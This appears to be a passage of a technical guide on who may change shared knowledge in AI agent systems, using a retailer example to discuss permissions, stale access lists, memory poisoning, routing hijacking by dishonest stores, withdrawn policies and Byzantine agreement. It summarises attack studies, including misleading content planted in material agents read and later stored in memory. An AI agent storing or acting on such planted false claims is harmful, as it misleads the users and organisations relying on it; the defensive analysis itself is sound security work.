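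## Who may change shared knowledge, and how false claims get in

An alert about two conflicting claims helps only if it reaches someone entitled to settle them. Someone who can write to a store isn't necessarily entitled to do so, since a clerk may be able to add notes but not decide on refunds. Ding and colleagues treat authority and scope as separate properties of every stored record. Authority permits the record to influence an action, and scope determines the users, tasks, tools, times or groups for which it may be used.

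### One owner for each subject and scope

At the retailer, the legal team might own the return policy, which the policy team publishes on its behalf, while each branch owns its opening hours. A register of owners could look like this:

| Subject | Scope | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Return window | All shops | Legal team |
| Return window | A branch with an approved exception | Branch manager, within limits set by the legal team |
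| Opening hours | One branch | Branch manager |
| Safety notices | All shops | Product safety team |

No single ranking of sources can reproduce this table. If headquarters always outranks the branches, the old closing time in the central directory overrides the southern branch's change from 18:00 to 17:00, and customers arrive after the branch has closed. If branches always outrank headquarters, a branch's note can override the national return policy.

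Choosing the entry with the latest date is no better. If the central directory exports all opening hours every night, the old 18:00 entry gets a new timestamp each morning and replaces the branch's correction again. A program should first look up the owner for the claim's subject and scope, then compare dates only between that owner's versions. MELD's authority gate applies a similar check to status changes.

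People who lack the authority to change a claim can still notice errors in it. Suppose the policy editor has typed 41 days instead of 14, and a clerk in the southern branch spots it. The clerk should send the claim's owner a proposal that names the claim and its version, the suggested value and the evidence. Correcting only the branch's copy would leave the error in every other shop, and adding a separate 14-day rule for the branch would look like a local exception. The owner can publish a new version, approve an exception for that branch or reject the proposal with a reason. If the owner doesn't reply by a deadline, the proposal should go to a deputy so that someone reviews it.

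### Different answers for different users

Two customers with the same access rights who ask about the same shop should get the same answer, but a branch manager and a customer should sometimes get different ones. Access rules can make an answer less complete, but they shouldn't make it false. Suppose the retailer plans to close the southern branch in April and has told only its managers. If a manager asks about April, the assistant can mention the closure. If a customer asks, the assistant should say that the retailer hasn't published opening hours for April yet. It shouldn't say "open as usual", which would be false even though it matches the information the customer's assistant can see.

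The simplest way to apply such rules is to retrieve the best passages and then discard those the user may not read. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of ways to protect retrieval systems, cites a study by Namboothiri in which this method still exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of basic queries. Discarding passages late can also spoil the answer, because if four of the top five are restricted, the answer depends on the one that remains. In two other studies, applying the rules inside the database before ranking stopped leaks between customer accounts. According to the survey, leaks return when a system has to infer permissions from ordinary text or when its metadata is faulty.

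Reconciliation can also expose restricted information, because a program that compares stores usually reads more than any one user is allowed to. If it finds that the closure plan contradicts a public page listing the branch's hours for April, showing both claims to everyone would reveal the plan. Even a notice that "a restricted document disagrees" would give customers a strong hint. The program should alert only people who are allowed to read both documents, and leave the public page for its owner to change.

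Exchanging embeddings instead of text doesn't keep the text confidential. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites 2023 work that recovered most of a text from its embedding, and concludes that whoever can read the vector store can read the documents. Hashes of short claims are also weak protection, since a recipient can hash likely claims and look for a match.

Summaries can also leak facts, because they may not mention that a source was private. *MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives each derived record only the permissions that all its sources share. If all staff may read one source and only managers may read the other, only managers may read the summary. This can hide harmless sentences, so the retailer may need a separate summary for each audience.

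MAP-Graph removes forbidden records before it ranks the rest by relevance and trust. If it only lowered their scores, a sufficiently relevant forbidden record could still be retrieved. In 2,700 synthetic tasks, agents succeeded more often without the permission filter, so a test that measured only useful answers would have favoured removing it, even though all the unauthorised reads occurred without the filter.

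### When a permission change arrives late

Permissions are data, so copies of them can also be stale. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Cáceres and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google handles this problem for services such as Drive, Photos and YouTube. The system holds more than two trillion access lists and copies them to dozens of data centres.

The main danger is that an assistant may apply an old permission to new text, which Google's engineers call the "new enemy" problem. Suppose the retailer removes a departing manager from the readers of a planning document at 10:00, and a colleague adds the closure date at 10:05. At 10:06 the former manager asks an assistant about the document. If the assistant checks a copy of the access list from 09:55, it finds the manager still listed and reveals the date.

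Zanzibar prevents this in three steps:

1. It gives every change to a permission or a document a timestamp that respects cause and effect, so the removal gets an earlier time than the added text.
2. When someone saves new text, Zanzibar checks the latest permissions and returns a token called a zookie, which encodes a time *T*<sub>c</sub>. The application stores the zookie with the new version.
3. When someone wants to read that version, the application sends the zookie along. Zanzibar must then use permissions from time *T*<sub>c</sub> or later, which include the removal.

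A check can use any sufficiently recent copy, so most checks don't need to contact a distant data centre. Zanzibar answered over 95% of checks within 10 milliseconds and was available more than 99.999% of the time over three years. Even with zookies, some removals don't take effect immediately. Text from before 10:00 has an older zookie, so the former manager might still be able to read it for a short time.

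An assistant's index needs the same protection. If the pipeline copies the list of readers onto every chunk, removing a reader takes full effect only after the pipeline has updated every chunk, summary and cached answer. Storing a zookie with each chunk and checking permissions at query time avoids that wait.

### How false claims enter

Good synchronisation spreads an accepted false claim as fast as a true one. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) lists three routes by which false claims enter shared memory. A malicious agent can write one directly, or an honest agent can read one in a web page or a tool's output and store it. In the third route, which is the hardest to detect, an agent behaves well for a long time and starts adding false claims once others trust it.

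Published attack success rates are hard to interpret without knowing what access the attacker is assumed to have. *SMSR* (2026) reports that MINJA, an attack by a user of the system, inserted false records in about 98% of attempts where several users shared one memory. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises much earlier work for assuming that the attacker can access the memory or the agent itself, or for relying on attacks that must store the same text hundreds of times. The newest benchmark, *MemoryDojo* (2026), limits the attacker to documents, messages and services that an otherwise harmless agent reads.

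In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested a similar outsider, who couldn't see or edit the memory, pose as the user, or change the agent's instructions. In 3,240 test cases, they placed misleading content in material that two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, read while working. OpenClaw stored the content in 34% of cases on average and HERMES in 67%. Once stored, it influenced a later session 17% of the time for OpenClaw and 65% for HERMES. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives a combined rate, for content being stored and then influencing a later session, of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES.

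Both agents used the same model, so their designs probably explain much of this gap. OpenClaw searches its memory only when it decides to, while HERMES saves information more readily and loads its memory into every session. These features help an agent remember false claims as well as useful facts.

Dash and colleagues also tried four filters designed to detect hidden instructions. The best caught 68% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts. It caught 84% of attacks with recognisable patterns, such as commands or repetition, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts. Retraining or adapting three of the filters helped little. A false sentence about a return window has no suspicious wording, so a filter has to compare it with what its author is authorised to say.

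The study used one model and left out memory shared by several users, so its rates may not apply to a federation.

### Stores that misstate their contents

In many federated systems, the server is not allowed to read the participants' documents. Each participant's store sends a profile of its contents instead, and the server uses the profiles to decide where to send a question. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, Mu's master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, examines what happens when a store sends a false profile, which Mu calls routing hijacking.

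In the basic test, each of 20 stores sent the average embedding of its documents. A dishonest store could imitate a physics collection with a profile based on 100 outside documents. When each honest store specialised in one subject, the dishonest store ranked first for 31% of physics questions and in the top three for 92%. When the honest stores each covered several subjects, their averages were less distinctive, and the dishonest store ranked first for 80% of physics questions.

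A trained neural router resisted better, ranking one dishonest store first for 2% of questions and in the top three for 22%. A language model that chose stores by their written descriptions did much worse. When three dishonest stores out of 160 claimed to cover every subject, it ranked one of them first for 73% of questions.

Encrypting the profiles did not change the hijack rates, because the system still ranked profiles by similarity. Encryption can also help a dishonest store by hiding which participant supplied a bad passage.

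Mu found that searching three stores per question instead of one did not reduce the number of false answers. The test used 100 questions and a system in which three dishonest stores returned false passages. With one store per question, 12 questions reached a dishonest store and 8 got a false answer. With three, 26 questions reached a dishonest store, but passages from honest stores often corrected the answer, and 8 were again false.

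In a separate medical test, four models answered exam questions, each accompanied by a forged reference. They were wrong 44% to 82% of the time. The worst model got only 19% right without any documents, so the forgeries don't explain all its errors, but the stronger models often missed questions they had previously answered correctly.

Mu first tried three filters from federated learning, where participants train a shared model and the server looks for unusual contributions. The filters failed when each honest store specialised in one subject, because every store then looked unusual. Krum, which rejects profiles far from their neighbours, left the hijack rate at 29.8%. The other two, which trim extreme values, raised it to about 32% because they altered the honest profiles more than the false one. Krum reduced hijacking from 80.5% to zero when all honest stores had similar mixtures of subjects,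 but it stopped working once the dishonest store mixed enough other subjects into its profile.

A reputation score worked better because it compares a store's claims with the documents it returns. Each store starts with a score of 1, and the server multiplies the store's similarity to the question by this score. After each search, the program that writes the answer measures how closely the returned documents match the question. If a store's match is below the median of the stores searched, its score is multiplied by 0.9. Otherwise, its score is divided by about 0.98, up to a maximum of 1.

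Over 500 questions, this reduced hijacking from 29.8% to 3.2% with specialised stores and from 79.6% to 7.8% with mixed ones. The remaining cases all occurred in the first 50 questions, before the scores started to change.

However, the score measures relevance, not truth. The dishonest store in this test imitated a physics collection but returned documents on other subjects, which are easy to detect. A store that returned false passages about physics could keep a perfect score. A group of dishonest stores could also lower the median. About five good responses make up for one bad one, so a store that only occasionally returns bad responses might go unpunished. Honest stores can lose points too, since the least relevant of three good responses falls below the median.

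### What each defence stops

| Defence | What it stops | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Signed authorship | Forged names and altered records | A false claim from a genuine author, or from an agent that believed a false document |
| Quarantine before promotion | Immediate spread from private notes to shared knowledge | A plausible claim that passes review |
| A limit on each source's influence | One participant outvoting the rest | Several accounts under one person's control |
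| Independent confirmation | Errors that only one source makes | An error with a common origin |
| Rollback | Continued use of a claim after someone discovers the error | Harm done before the discovery, and actions that nobody can undo |

Signatures are a sensible first step because the other measures depend on knowing who wrote what. Confirming a claim requires evidence from a separate source, such as the legal team's signed approval of the exception in the staff note.

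Quarantine has the most direct experimental support. *MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of eight agents in which an attacker controlled three. Those three could add misleading records during ordinary work or write to any store they could reach, but they couldn't edit other agents' private memories. The MAPLE-Guard system checks a record when an agent writes it, retrieves it, moves it to shared memory or reuses it from another agent. It calculates a risk score from signals such as the record's origin, history and wording, and requires a lower score to share a record than to keep it private.

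In one set of tests, with checks only at retrieval, 21.6% of the honest agents' final outputs were both wrong and exposed to a poisoned record. Using all four checks reduced this to 0.1%. In another set, removing only the check before sharing raised the figure from 0.9% to 14.5%, more than removing any other check. At the retailer, a branch's note could stay searchable within the branch while the branch manager or the legal team reviewed it for wider use.

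MAPLE-Guard was much weaker in other tests. In one test with attacks through tool outputs, it reduced damage only from 84% to 56%, while a simple retrieval filter reduced it to 32%. With 50 agents, it lowered damage from 24.3% to 21.8%. The system also relies on accurate records of origin and, in its full version, on an evaluator with access to the correct answers. Without that feedback, damage in the first set of tests rose from 0.1% to 16.3%. Retailers rarely have such an evaluator, so their results would probably be worse.

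### Rollback that reaches the reader

Ding and colleagues call rollback the rarest capability in a stored record's life cycle. Restoring an entire store to an earlier time can also erase valid updates. If a false return window was entered at 09:00 and the retailer restored the 08:59 version at noon, it would also lose the new opening hours that a branch had saved at 10:00. It is better to withdraw only the false claim and everything derived from it, but the system needs the links between records to find what was derived.

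Marking a claim as withdrawn may not keep it out of answers. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) gave five memory systems an old policy and its replacement, then asked nine models to make decisions that depended on them. With no attacker involved, two setups returned the withdrawn policy and ranked it above the current one in every scenario. One did this by default, and the other only after the testers had turned off its normal filter. The models chose the unsafe action in 43% of trials.

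Telling the models to ignore outdated facts reduced the rate only to 37%, because the text they received didn't show which policy was outdated. Filtering out withdrawn records before retrieval reduced it to zero in 1,620 trials. A signature would not have helped, because the organisation really had written the old policy. Searching the same store again doesn't provide independent confirmation.

The filter works only if the system has recorded the withdrawal. When Shen and colleagues supplied nine withdrawals as ordinary text, three systems recorded none of them, and the other two recorded four and six. The retailer should therefore withdraw claims through an explicit command, then search every data store to check that they no longer appear. It also has to restrict who can use the command, because anyone who can withdraw the 14-day rule can bring back the 30-day one.

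### Agreement among dishonest participants

The quorums in the earlier database examples are designed for machines that may fail but never send false information. In a Byzantine failure, a participant can do anything, including sending different values to different machines. Byzantine fault tolerance means that the machines that are working correctly still agree on the same records in the same order.

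Standard protocols of this kind use 3*f* + 1 machines to tolerate *f* dishonest ones, and accept a record only when 2*f* + 1 machines confirm it. Any two groups of that size have at least

2(2*f* + 1) − (3*f* + 1) = *f* + 1

machines in common, so at least one of these is honest. With four machines and one liar, three must confirm each record. Suppose the liar confirms 14 days to some machines and 60 days to others as version 8 of the policy. Both values can't be accepted, because at least one honest machine would have to confirm both, and honest machines confirm only one value per version.

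This protects the record against a dishonest server, but the machines can still agree on a false record. If the policy editor signs a version with 41 days, the honest machines will agree on 41. The guarantee fails if more than *f* machines are dishonest, which may happen if one administrator controls all four. This protection would be most useful in a federation of separate companies that don't trust any one member to keep the official record. A single retailer may benefit more from having a second person check the number.

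### Urgent corrections

Review keeps some false claims out, but it also delays true ones. Suppose a fraction *p* of proposed corrections are wrong. Leaving an existing error in place causes harm *L* per hour, and publishing a wrong correction causes harm *M* per hour. If review takes the same time before or after publication and a reversal takes effect at once, publishing first causes less expected harm when

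*M*/*L* < (1 − *p*)/*p*.

The length of the review cancels out because it affects both sides equally. If 2% of proposals are wrong, the limit is 49. Correcting 41 days to 14 probably passes this test, since the two errors would do about equal harm. A new bank account for supplier payments doesn't, because a false one could send a large sum to a thief.

The estimate of *p* must include deliberate attacks. If immediate publication attracts so many attacks that half of all proposals are false, the limit falls to 1. The formula also does not account for irreversible harm, and a disconnected branch might keep a wrong correction long after headquarters has withdrawn it.

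Adding a safety warning should be easier than removing one, because a missing warning does far more harm than a false one. Any branch manager could be allowed to add a warning at once, with an expiry time and an immediate alert to the product safety team. Only that team should be able to remove a warning, and a second member should confirm the removal. If the team can't finish its review before the warning expires, it should extend the warning.
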